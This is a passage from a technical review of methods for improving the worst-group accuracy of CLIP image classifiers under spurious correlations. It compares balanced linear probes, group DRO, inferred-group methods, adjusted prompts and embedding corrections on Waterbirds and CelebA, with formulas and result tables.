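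Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, as the logistic loss of a linear probe is, the group DRO solution is also a minimizer of the loss reweighted by some fixed set of group weights. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem, and inverse group size is only a guess at them. In their experiments with fine-tuned networks, weighting by inverse group size gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO.

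Group DRO needs a limit on how closely the classifier fits its training data. A network that fits every training image almost perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Without strong regularization, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, no better than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, because small groups are easier to overfit. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

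### CLIP probes with true group labels

In every comparison below, training with group labels greatly improves accuracy on the worst group but lowers average accuracy somewhat. Dai and Joshi used Deep Feature Reweighting, and Setlur and colleagues used group DRO.

| Dataset | Study | Encoder | Ordinary probe | Probe trained with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Dai and Joshi | ResNet | 61.4 / 96.6 | 80.4 / 94.2 |
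| | Dai and Joshi | ViT | 72.3 / 97.8 | 85.7 / 97.5 |
| | Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 70.7 / 98.8 | 93.2 / 94.4 |
| CelebA | Dai and Joshi | ResNet | 38.9 / 95.3 | 89.8 / 91.4 |
| | Dai and Joshi | ViT | 47.2 / 94.8 | 89.4 / 90.7 |
| | Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 54.8 / 95.0 | 90.8 / 92.3 |

*Worst-group / average accuracy in percent.*

The gains are larger on CelebA, where ordinary probes had trailed zero-shot CLIP. Setlur and colleagues' best zero-shot result there was 86.7%, from a prompt that told CLIP to ignore the spurious attribute. All three balanced probes beat it by about 3 to 4 points. So the ordinary probes trailed because of how they were trained, and the embedding already contained the information needed to recognize blond men.

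On Waterbirds, the two transformer probes seem to differ in how much they use the background. Setlur and colleagues' probe has a robustness gap of about 1 point, which is consistent with nearly ignoring the background. Dai and Joshi's has a gap of 12 points and lost almost no average accuracy, which suggests that it still partly used the background. Differences between the encoders could also contribute.

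Dai and Joshi repeated the exercise for 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between women and men. The attributes ranged from eyeglasses and hats to straight hair and narrow eyes. Worst-group accuracy exceeded 75% for more than 25 of them and 95% for the five easiest. Linear classifiers on CLIP's embedding can therefore work for both genders on many different attributes, although a few attributes remained hard even with balanced training.

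### Coupled features and what a probe can recover

These results conflict with a literal reading of the theorem by Setlur and colleagues, who say that contrastive pretraining almost fully couples the bird feature with the background and describe this as "no linear separability". If that were true of real CLIP embeddings, no linear probe could do well on all four groups, but their own group DRO probe classifies at least 93.2% of every group correctly.

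The formulas in the theorem do not require such strong coupling. For $p=0.95$ and $\sigma_r=1$, the two image features in their solution are approximately

$$\phi_1=0.58\,x_r-0.58\,x_c,\qquad \phi_2=0.41\,x_r+0.82\,x_c.$$

The zero-shot classifier uses $\phi_2$ alone, but a probe can use both features:

$$0.82\,\phi_1+0.58\,\phi_2\approx 0.71\,x_r.$$

The background cancels out. Each feature mixes bird and background, but two different mixtures are enough to recover both. Bird and background would be fully coupled only if the embedding had a single dimension. The theorem therefore explains why the prompts produce poor weights, but it doesn't rule out a linear probe that has good ones.

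High accuracy on all four Waterbirds groups does not show that a probe ignores backgrounds in general, because the test images use the same few kinds of scene as the training images. Balancing breaks the correlation between the class and the attribute that defines the groups, but a second attribute can stay correlated with the class. In UrbanCars, for example, a probe trained on data balanced only for the scene could still rely on the nearby object.

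### Prompting for the background

Group labels usually require human work, but CLIP can supply some of them. On Waterbirds, Setlur and colleagues identified the background with the prompts "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest", which had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 59.4% for their class prompts. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 95.0% for the spurious attribute and 77.7% for the label.

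Prompting for Robustness uses prompts to assign a background to every training image. It combines the predicted background with the known class to form groups, then trains a linear probe on the frozen embeddings with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, within 3 points of the probes trained with true group labels.

This result is better than the accuracy of the prompts might suggest, because even a low error rate can put many wrong images in a rare group. The background prompts averaged 96.3% accuracy. If that average weights groups by their training proportions and the error rate is the same on training images, about 176 of the 4,795 images get the wrong background. Given the worst-group accuracy, at most 23 of these are minority images. At least 153 majority images would therefore join about 217 true members in the inferred minority groups, so about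 two fifths of the images in those groups would not belong there.

Training probably still works partly because CLIP's mistakes are not random. If CLIP takes a waterbird's lake for land, the background information in that embedding probably points toward "landbird". The probe then needs evidence from the bird to classify the image correctly, much as it would for a waterbird that is actually on land.

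Setlur and colleagues also prove a bound in which the average error of the background prompts adds directly to the probe's worst-group error. However, the proof uses this average instead of the share of misassigned images within each group. For a rare group, that share can be many times larger than the average, as the Waterbirds calculation shows, so the measured accuracies are better evidence for the method than the bound is.

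The group labels can also come from a model other than CLIP. Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images, to check 2,400 chest X-rays for drainage tubes. These tubes treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut for diagnosing one. With embeddings from MedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images, the method raised a probe's worst-group accuracy from 51.8% to 68.6% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The worst group was not the smallest, so equalizing group sizes might not have helped it. GPT-4V's labels also defined the test groups, so any errors in them affect both training and evaluation.

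### Groups inferred from mistakes

Other methods can be used without knowing what the spurious attribute is. They rely on the assumption that a biased classifier mostly fails on minority groups, and use its mistakes in place of group labels. Zhang and Ré grouped images by whether zero-shot CLIP classified them correctly, then trained linear probes on balanced versions of these groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, instead gave more weight to images that an ordinarily trained classifier predicted poorly.

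The table compares these approaches with two others discussed below. The figures for Qiu and colleagues' method come from Zhu and colleagues, who ran it on CLIP.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe (Zhang and Ré) | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| Zero-shot errors, larger group cut down | 63.9 / 91.8 | 76.9 / 92.5 | 51.9 / 95.7 | 76.3 / 92.1 |
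| Zero-shot errors, smaller group repeated | 51.3 / 92.4 | 89.6 / 91.8 | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 48.4 / 89.3 | 53.4 / 94.3 | 73.4 / 88.2 | 70.0 / 85.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |

*Worst-group / average accuracy in percent.*

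Zhang and Ré's probes with inferred groups did well on CelebA and poorly on Waterbirds. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, repeating the misclassified images left worst-group accuracy at 65.9%, the same as the ordinary probe's, and removing images from the larger group lowered it to 51.9%. The gains with ResNet-50 look bigger than they are, because the ordinary probe was probably undertrained.

The transformer's zero-shot mistakes are poor predictors of an image's background. In Yang and colleagues' measurements of a close relative of this encoder, zero-shot CLIP misclassified 66% of waterbirds on land and 44% of waterbirds on water. At those rates, the transformer would misclassify about 37 training waterbirds on land and 470 on water. Only 7% of the misclassified waterbirds would be on land, compared with 5% of all training waterbirds, so giving more weight to the mistakes would barely weaken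 the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds.

On CelebA, part of the gain may come from balancing the classes rather than from identifying blond men. *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, reports that class balancing alone sometimes accounts for a significant part of the improvement from retraining a last layer. The toy formula used earlier for minority-group accuracy gives a rough size for this effect. With the classes weighted equally, the log-odds against the correct class fall from 3.9 to 2.1 for a blond man and from 4.1 to 2.9 for a waterbird on land. Predicted accuracy rises from 45% to 70% for blond men and from 54% to 69% for waterbirds on land. A probe's training set already has class labels, so anyone comparing a probe with a prompt could balance the classes without collecting more labels.

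### Project-Probe-Aggregate

A classifier's mistakes are more useful as group labels when it relies heavily on the background. Zhu and colleagues' Project-Probe-Aggregate (2025) deliberately builds such a classifier. Like Dai and Joshi's method, it projects out part of the embedding, but it removes information about the class and keeps information about the background.

**Project.** Let the rows of $Z$ be the text embeddings of the class prompts. The matrix

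$$\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$$

removes from an image embedding everything that lies along those prompts. A linear classifier trained on what remains has lost much of the information about the bird, so it uses the background instead. In the extreme case where nothing about the bird survives and the background matches it 95% of the time, a linear regression of the class (±1) on the background (±1) gives the background a weight of 0.9. If a perfect bird feature were also available, the weight would be zero.

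**Probe.** Within each class, the method divides the training images into those that the biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. With two classes this makes four inferred groups. A new linear probe on the full embeddings then learns to predict the group, with a score $h_g$ for each. If $\beta_g$ is the share of training images in group $g$, the loss for an image from group $g$ is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(h_g+\tau\ln\beta_g)}{\sum_{g'}\exp(h_{g'}+\tau\ln\beta_{g'})},$$

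where $\tau$ is a setting close to 1. The added terms account for how common each group is, so the learned weights don't have to. With the true Waterbirds groups and $\tau=1$, a waterbird on land would start 4.1 points behind a landbird on land during training, and its image would have to make up the difference. At test time the method drops these terms.

The last step, aggregation, sums the weight vectors of the groups in each class. The result is still a linear probe, with one weight vector per class.

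A small example shows why the sum helps. Suppose the embedding consists of a bird reading $x_r$ and a background reading $x_c$, with independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $s^2$. Apart from constants, the score of the group with class $y$ and background $c$ is

$$h_{y,c}=\frac{y\,x_r}{\sigma^2}+\frac{c\,x_c}{s^2}.$$

Adding the scores for $c=+1$ and $c=-1$ cancels the background term and leaves $2y\,x_r/\sigma^2$.

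Zhu and colleagues present this sum as the best possible classifier when every group counts equally, but their proof has a gap. It derives a rule that adds the likelihoods of a class's groups, then replaces the likelihoods with their logarithms, which can change the prediction. The two rules agree in the small example, but in general the sum of logarithms is an approximation, useful because it keeps the classifier linear.

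Project-Probe-Aggregate infers groups more accurately than earlier methods. With ResNet-50, its biased classifier misclassified 80.4% of the worst training group, and 44.3% of the images in the inferred minority belonged to that group. The corresponding figures for zero-shot errors were 46.4% and 15.6%. These percentages are consistent with the worst group being the 56 waterbirds on land, so Project-Probe-Aggregate found about 45 of them among roughly 100 flagged images, compared with 26 among about 170 for zero-shot errors.

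To see which parts of the method matter, Zhu and colleagues removed them one at a time with ResNet-50.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, no correction for group frequency | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
| Correction for group frequency, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Both | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Correction with true group labels | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

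*Worst-group accuracy in percent.*

Correcting for group frequency makes a large difference on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Projection adds about 3 points on Waterbirds and 21 on CelebA. On all three datasets, the method with both steps comes within 2.5 points of its results with true labels. Its worst-group accuracy also stayed high when Zhu and colleagues assigned random subgroup labels to up to 10% of the training images.

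Inferred group labels can give better results than true ones, because the training procedure also matters. In the same study, group DRO with true group labels reached 75.1% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, 9 points below Project-Probe-Aggregate, which did not use them. With ViT-L/14, group DRO did better, reaching 90.8% compared with 87.2% for Project-Probe-Aggregate. Group DRO directly minimizes the worst group's training loss, so its low ResNet-50 result is probably due to the training settings or overfitting.

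Project-Probe-Aggregate depends on the text encoder representing the classes well. Zhu and colleagues give the example of diagnosing an illness from X-rays, where CLIP's prompt embeddings may contain too little medical knowledge for the projection to remove the right information.

### Linear probes and small nonlinear networks

If the class information were present in CLIP's embedding but not linearly accessible, a nonlinear classifier should do much better than a balanced linear probe. Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter offers a useful comparison. An adapter is a two-layer network that transforms a frozen embedding $u$ into

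$$f(u)=W_2^\top\max(0,\,W_1^\top u),$$

and the method then compares the result with the class prompts, as in zero-shot classification. The middle layer is much narrower than the embedding.

With ordinary training, adapters for ViT-L/14 reached worst-group accuracies of 78.4% on Waterbirds but only 36.7% on CelebA. Zhang and Ré add a contrastive objective to adapter training. It takes an image that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies and moves its transformed embedding toward those of correctly classified images of the same class and away from those of the most similar images of other classes. They also repeat misclassified images so that each batch contains as many of them as correctly classified ones.

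On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the contrastive adapter reached 86.9%, while linear probes trained on the same zero-shot errors reached at most 65.9%. Nonlinearity may not explain this gap, since Project-Probe-Aggregate matched or beat the adapter with a linear classifier in all four comparisons in the table above. It also scored 1.3 to 2.8 points higher than the adapter on Waterbirds with three other CLIP encoders. With ResNet-50, it trains 4,096 weights, compared with about 263,000 for the adapter.

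Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of linearity more directly by replacing their linear layer with a two-layer network. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. Fine-tuning the entire encoder changed it by −1.3 to +0.7 points. On these benchmarks, the choice of training groups and loss matters much more for worst-group accuracy than whether the classifier is linear.

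Despite these results, the final embedding may lack information that some tasks need. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard needed attributes before its last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers. Even a group-balanced probe did poorly on Zaazou and Thomas's COCO gender task, possibly because CLIP had discarded such attributes before its final embedding.

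### The cost in labels and average accuracy

Most of these methods use group labels at some stage. Zhang and Ré, like Zhu and colleagues, trained without them but used group-labelled validation images to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to train the classifier. The results on BAR are an exception, because that dataset has no validation set. Project-Probe-Aggregate scored 76.8% on it with ResNet-50, against 54.9% for the ordinary probe, and 91.5% with ViT-L/14, against 89.0%. It also beat zero-shot CLIP, by 2 and 10 points respectively.

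Average accuracy falls because the background helps predict the bird on data like the training set. On Waterbirds, Setlur and colleagues' group DRO probe had 4.4 points lower average accuracy than the ordinary probe but 22.5 points higher accuracy on the worst group. The better choice depends on how often the background will mismatch the bird in use, as it does in 5% of the training images. If the group DRO probe's average stayed near 94%, the reported accuracies imply that the ordinary probe would have the higher average until at least a fifth of the images were mismatched. A user who expects few mismatches and cares only about average accuracy therefore has reason to prefer the ordinary probe. The group DRO probe is safer when the mix of backgrounds is unknown or when errors on rare groups are especially harmful.

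### When the minority group is missing

Reweighting needs some training examples that break the correlation. If every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, bird type and background stay perfectly correlated however the images are weighted. Group DRO then has only two groups to compare, which are the same as the two classes. A probe that uses only the background can fit both groups, so the training loss doesn't penalize it for ignoring the bird.

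A few training images that break the spurious correlation can be enough to improve worst-group accuracy. Zhang and Ré cut the Waterbirds training set to 100 images while keeping the group proportions, which left one image in the smallest group. Their contrastive adapter still scored 20.8 points above zero-shot CLIP on the worst group. The gain may not come from that one image, because the adapter starts from CLIP's own prompts and the other minority group also had a few images.

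When the training set contains no exceptions to the correlation, they have to come from another source. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds without any minority images. It classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds but weighted that information poorly. A frozen CLIP encoder has an advantage here because correlations in the new training set cannot affect what it encodes.

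Artificial images can supply the missing combinations. On ImageNet-9, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures that paired objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy rose on new random pairings, on objects against black backgrounds and on objects in front of paintings. Adding the original photographs to the retraining data preserved most of the accuracy on ordinary images. This approach requires outlines of the objects instead of group labels. It works only for attributes that can be cut out and swapped, which is much easier for a background than for the gender of a person in a photograph.

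## Improved prompts, corrected embeddings and mixtures of prompt and probe

Balanced training can raise a probe's worst-group accuracy by 20 points or more, so comparing a balanced probe with a plain prompt would be one-sided. Other methods improve zero-shot classification, also with the encoder frozen. Some of them bring it close to an ordinary probe on Waterbirds and well above one on CelebA. Most of these methods require someone to name the spurious attribute, and a few use more labelled data than the term "zero-shot" suggests.

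### Prompts that name the background

One simple change is to write a prompt for each group instead of each class. The Waterbirds dataset then has four prompts, such as "a waterbird on a land background", and the classifier outputs the bird type named in the best-matching prompt. The user has to know the spurious attribute but needs no labelled images.

Zhang and Ré tested such group prompts on two CLIP encoders. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested them on two CLIP encoders and two other image-text models, ALIGN and AltCLIP.

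| Study | Encoder | Waterbirds, plain → group prompts | CelebA, plain → group prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 36.6 → 55.9 | 74.0 → 70.8 |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 → 27.4 | 62.1 → 72.4 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 27.9 → 43.5 | 72.7 → 74.9 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 27.3 → 10.4 | 74.3 → 68.9 |
| Adila and colleagues | ALIGN | 50.3 → 5.8 | 77.2 → 67.4 |
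| Adila and colleagues | AltCLIP | 35.8 → 29.4 | 79.7 → 79.0 |

*Worst-group accuracy in percent.*

Group prompts helped in only five of the twelve comparisons. With ViT-L/14, the two studies report opposite effects on both datasets, although their example prompts for Waterbirds differ by only a few words.

A short calculation suggests why naming the background is unreliable. Let $t_{y,a}$ be the embedding of the prompt for class $y$ and background $a$. The score of class $y$ is the larger of its two prompt scores. If the text encoder simply added a class part and a background part, so that $t_{y,a}=p_y+q_a$, then

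$$\max_a\, t_{y,a}\cdot\hat u \;=\; p_y\cdot\hat u+\max_a\, q_a\cdot\hat u.$$

The last term is the same for both classes, so it cancels and the prediction would depend only on $p_y$. If the word "waterbird" is associated with water, that association would still be in $p_y$. Group prompts can therefore help only if adding "on a land background" changes how the encoder represents "waterbird". CLIP's training doesn't guarantee that it will, or that the change will be an improvement.

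The failures extend beyond one small group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) reports that group prompts lowered ViT-L/14's average accuracy on the Waterbirds test images from 83.7% to 56.1%. Waterbirds make up only 22% of those images, so even if every waterbird was misclassified, at least 28% of the landbirds must have been too.

Group prompts work better when the groups are kinds of object. In Zhang and Ré's experiments on Living-17, these prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 6% to 30% with ResNet-50 and from 4% to 48% with ViT-L/14. On Nonliving-26, a similar benchmark of man-made objects, ResNet-50 went from 6% to 56%, well above the linear probe's 32%. In these cases the extra words specify which subclasses belong to each class.

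A prompt can also mention the attribute as something to ignore. Setlur and colleagues got 86.7% on CelebA this way, the highest zero-shot figure for that dataset in any of the studies discussed here.

### Choosing a prompt by class separation

When nobody knows the spurious attribute, one can still choose among ordinary templates. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with 80 general-purpose templates and pick one for each image. If $\hat w_c^{(j)}$ is the embedding of class $c$ in template $j$, the separation score is

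$$\sigma_j=\max_c\ \hat w_c^{(j)}\cdot\hat u\;-\;\min_c\ \hat w_c^{(j)}\cdot\hat u.$$

The method classifies the image with the template that has the highest score. It needs no labels, no training and no description of the bias.

Ye and colleagues argue that a prompt affected by a spurious association gives the two classes similar scores, so a wide separation indicates that the prompt captures the object. This reasoning is incomplete because a strong association with the background can also separate the scores, in favor of the wrong class. Suppose an image of a waterbird in a forest has cosine similarities of 0.27 with "waterbird" and 0.25 with "landbird" under one template, and 0.24 and 0.28 under another. The method picks the second template because its separation is 0.04 rather than 0.02, which changes the prediction from waterbird to landbird.

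The evidence for the score is better on CelebA than on Waterbirds. On CelebA, Ye and colleagues found that templates with higher separation tended to have higher worst-group accuracy for all five models they tested. Their method averaged 80.6% on the worst group, compared with 74.9% for a random template and 73.2% for an ensemble of all 80. On Waterbirds, the method averaged 44.9%, a random template 40.1% and the ensemble 36.2%. The order reversed for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where the method scored 41.3%, a random template 45.8% and the ensemble 48.4%.

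### Projecting out a direction described in words

Instead of changing the prompts, RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, changes the embeddings. It asks a language model for the spurious differences between the classes and gets answers such as "water background" and "land background". The text encoder embeds both phrases, and their difference gives a direction $v$. RoboShot then applies the projection that Dai and Joshi used with background photographs, removing the part of each image embedding $u$ that lies along $v$:

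$$u\;\leftarrow\;u-\frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

RoboShot also prompts for true differences, such as "short beak" and "long beak", and doubles the component along each resulting direction.

Adila and colleagues give an example with two coordinates, one for water and one for landbird. A landbird over water has the embedding $(0.7,\,0.3)$, and the "waterbird" prompt has $(0.4,\,-0.6)$, so their dot product is $0.28-0.18=0.1$. The "landbird" prompt is the exact opposite and scores $-0.1$, so the classifier wrongly answers "waterbird". If the language model's description gives the direction $v=(0.9,\,0.1)$, which is mostly water but contains some landbird, projecting out $v$ changes the image embedding to about $(-0.02,\,0.22)$. The "landbird" prompt then scores 0.14 and the "waterbird" prompt −0.14, so the answer is correct. Because $v$ is imprecise, the projection also removes about a quarter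 of the landbird component, which does no harm here but could change the answer for a bird that is harder to recognize.

RoboShot uses the same directions for every image, so its classifier is still linear and a probe could learn the same weights.

On Waterbirds, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 54.4% with ViT-B/32 and from 27.3% to 45.2% with ViT-L/14. With ViT-B/32, most of the gain came from removing the harmful directions, which alone reached 50.4%, while the boosting step alone reached only 30.2%. Combining the steps mattered more with ViT-L/14, where removal alone reached 35.8% and boosting alone 29.8%. With ALIGN, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0%.

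The results depend heavily on the language model that writes the descriptions. ChatGPT's descriptions gave the 54.4%, while those from GPT-2, LLaMA and Flan-T5 gave 39.9%, 36.5% and 32.4% with the same image encoder. On CelebA, Flan-T5's descriptions gave 68.2%, below the 72.7% of plain prompts, although Adila and colleagues write that weaker language models still beat plain prompts.

### Shifting embeddings along a text direction

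Lu and colleagues object that a projection deletes all variation along $v$, including whatever part of it describes the bird. Their method, TIE, subtracts a fixed amount instead. For each background $a$, it embeds a prompt such as "a photo with a water background" and scales the result to length one, which gives $v_a$. It then computes the average component of images with that background along $v_a$ and subtracts it:

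$$u\;\leftarrow\;u-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\operatorname{average}\,(u\cdot v_a)\ \text{over images with background } a.$$

If two lake pictures have components of 0.30 and 0.24 along the water direction, the projection sets both to zero, while the translation subtracts the average, 0.27, and leaves 0.03 and −0.03. In Lu and colleagues' toy model, the projection gives better worst-group accuracy than the translation only when the text direction isolates the background almost perfectly.

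The effect on a two-class decision is easy to work out. The difference between the class scores becomes

$$(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)\cdot u\;-\;\lambda_a\,(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)\cdot v_a.$$

The second term is a constant for each background. TIE therefore does not change the prompts' weights, but gives land pictures and water pictures different thresholds for "waterbird". This also limits how much it can achieve. In the earlier estimate from Yang and colleagues' group accuracies, the best single threshold gave a worst-group accuracy of about 67% for ViT-L/14 and 52% for ResNet-50. The same calculation with two thresholds gives about 76% and 73%.

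TIE reached 78.8% with ViT-L/14, close to this estimate, but only 53.0% with ResNet-50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the background direction in ResNet-50's image embeddings is not aligned with the one from the text encoder, which would make the shifts the wrong size.

TIE requires a background label for every test image, which users rarely have. A variant called TIE* infers the background from the background prompt that best matches the image. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% with TIE to 61.6% with TIE* using ViT-L/14, and from 53.0% to 34.1% using ResNet-50, the latter slightly below the accuracy of plain prompts. Averaging five descriptions of each background, such as "ocean", "lake" and "river" for water, added about 4 points with ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 but nothing with ViT-L/14.

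Lu and colleagues nearly closed the gap using only background labels. They trained a small network on up to 1,000 labeled images and used its predictions in place of the prompts. With 1,000 images, worst-group accuracy for ViT-B/32 almost matched that of TIE with true labels. On CelebA, where CLIP easily recognizes the annotated gender, TIE and TIE* differ by less than 3 points.

Lu and colleagues also tried a medical task using ISIC, a collection of skin photographs in which colour patches often appear next to benign lesions. Here the text had to describe something less familiar than water. With BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for biomedical images, worst-group accuracy was 42.2% for plain prompts, 12.1% for group prompts, 61.1% for TIE* and 65.9% for TIE.

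### Density-aware translation

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, rescale the similarity between an image and each group prompt. They collect a small set of reference images for every group and measure how isolated a test image is among them. The measure, $D_{y,a}$, compares the distance from the test image to its $k$th nearest reference image with the same distance for the reference images around it. A value well above 1 means that the test image is unusual for that group. The adjusted score is

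$$\tilde s_{y,a}=\frac{s_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a}+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}},$$

where $s_{y,a}$ is the cosine with the group prompt, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The method also computes an average score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score of either kind.

The method trains no weights, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues count it as zero-shot. But it needs class labels for its reference images, because it sorts them by both class and background. A variant marked with an asterisk infers the background from prompts but still uses the true class labels. For Waterbirds, the main version uses 56 training images per group, as many as a fully balanced training subset would contain, so a probe trained on such a subset is a fairer comparison than a prompt.

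The labelled images can also outweigh the text. With $\lambda=10$, the value used for the main version on Waterbirds, a difference of less than 1% in $D$ cancels the difference between cosines of 0.27 and 0.25. The classifier then behaves much like a nearest-neighbour rule with a small contribution from the prompts. The balance of the reference set probably explains much of the classifier's success. When Zhang and Ré gave each test image the class of its nearest image in the full, unbalanced training set, ResNet-50 scored 39.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 19.4% on that of CelebA.

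### Results on matching encoders

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Ye and colleagues used different plain prompts than the other studies did, so their baseline has its own row. The remaining figures come from Lu and colleagues and from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, who share a baseline.

| Method | Needs besides class names | Waterbirds ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds ResNet-50 | CelebA ViT-B/32 | CelebA ViT-L/14 | CelebA ResNet-50 |
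|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | Nothing | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| Group prompts | Attribute named | 43.5 | 10.4 | 49.8 | 74.9 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| RoboShot | Language model that names the attribute | 54.4 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 74.0 |
| TIE* | Attribute named | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| TIE | Attribute named and known for each test image | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 75.3 |
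| Density-aware translation* | Attribute named; reference images with class labels | 64.0 | 79.8 | 63.7 | 78.5 | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| Density-aware translation | Attribute named; reference images with class and attribute labels | 75.1 | 83.3 | 75.1 | 78.5 | 84.9 | 80.8 |
| Plain prompts (Ye and colleagues) | Nothing | 27.5 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| SAGE | Nothing | 46.0 | 47.8 | 41.3 | 76.0 | 83.9 | 77.5 |

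Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 69.6% instead of 26.6% for RoboShot with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. This is probably a copying error, because the gap of 42.45 points in the same row fits only 26.6%.

Among the methods that use no labels, TIE* does best on Waterbirds with the two transformers. It scores 61.2% with ViT-B/32, about 4 points above the ordinary probe of Zhu and colleagues, and 61.6% with ViT-L/14, about 4 points below Zhang and Ré's. On CelebA, it scores 82.0% with ViT-L/14, far above every ordinary probe discussed earlier but 7 to 9 points below the probes trained with true group labels. A user who can name the attribute but has no labelled images can therefore remove much of the prompt's disadvantage on Waterbirds.

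That conclusion depends on which results for TIE* are accurate. When Ye and colleagues ran it, they got 39.1% for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, more than 22 points below the original result. For ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds they got 55.8%, which is also below the original result, but by less. For ResNet-50 on CelebA they got 65.8%, lower than they got with plain prompts.

*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) learns nonlinear transformations of the image and text embeddings that make them depend strongly on the class and weakly on the spurious attribute. The method can use true class labels or start from CLIP's own predictions and update them during training. Either way, it needs prompts that name the attribute, and Dehdashtian and colleagues chose its settings using validation images with attribute labels. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.1% without class labels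 and 86.0% with them. On CelebA, it was 86.1% without class labels and 85.2% with them.

### Averaging the prompt and the probe

A user with labelled images does not have to choose between the two classifiers. Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging them in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), under the name WiSE-FT. For a linear probe on the same embedding as the prompts, the mixture has weights

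$$w_c^{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat w_c+\alpha\,w_c,$$

where $\hat w_c$ comes from the text encoder and $w_c$ from the probe. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot classifier and $\alpha=1$ gives the probe. Averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores, because both are linear, provided the embeddings and the zero-shot scores have the same scaling in both calculations. Averaging their probabilities could give different answers.

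Two hypothetical CelebA images show how a mixture can be more accurate than either the prompt or the probe alone. A positive score means "blond", a negative score means "not blond", and $\alpha=0.5$.

| Image | Zero-shot score | Probe score | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Dark-haired woman | +1 | −4 | −1.5 |

The probe misclassifies the man and the zero-shot classifier misclassifies the woman, but the mixture gets both right. If both classifiers were wrong about an image, every mixture would be too, so mixing can help only where the two make different mistakes.

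On CelebA, the zero-shot classifier of Zhang and Ré labels too many people blond, while their probe labels too few. Mixing the two raised worst-group accuracy to 85.6% with ResNet-50, compared with 74.0% for zero-shot and 11.9% for the probe. With ViT-L/14 it reached 80.0%, compared with 62.1% and 28.3%. Part of this gain may come simply from a better balance between blond and non-blond predictions, which could be tested by adding a constant to the zero-shot score for one class.

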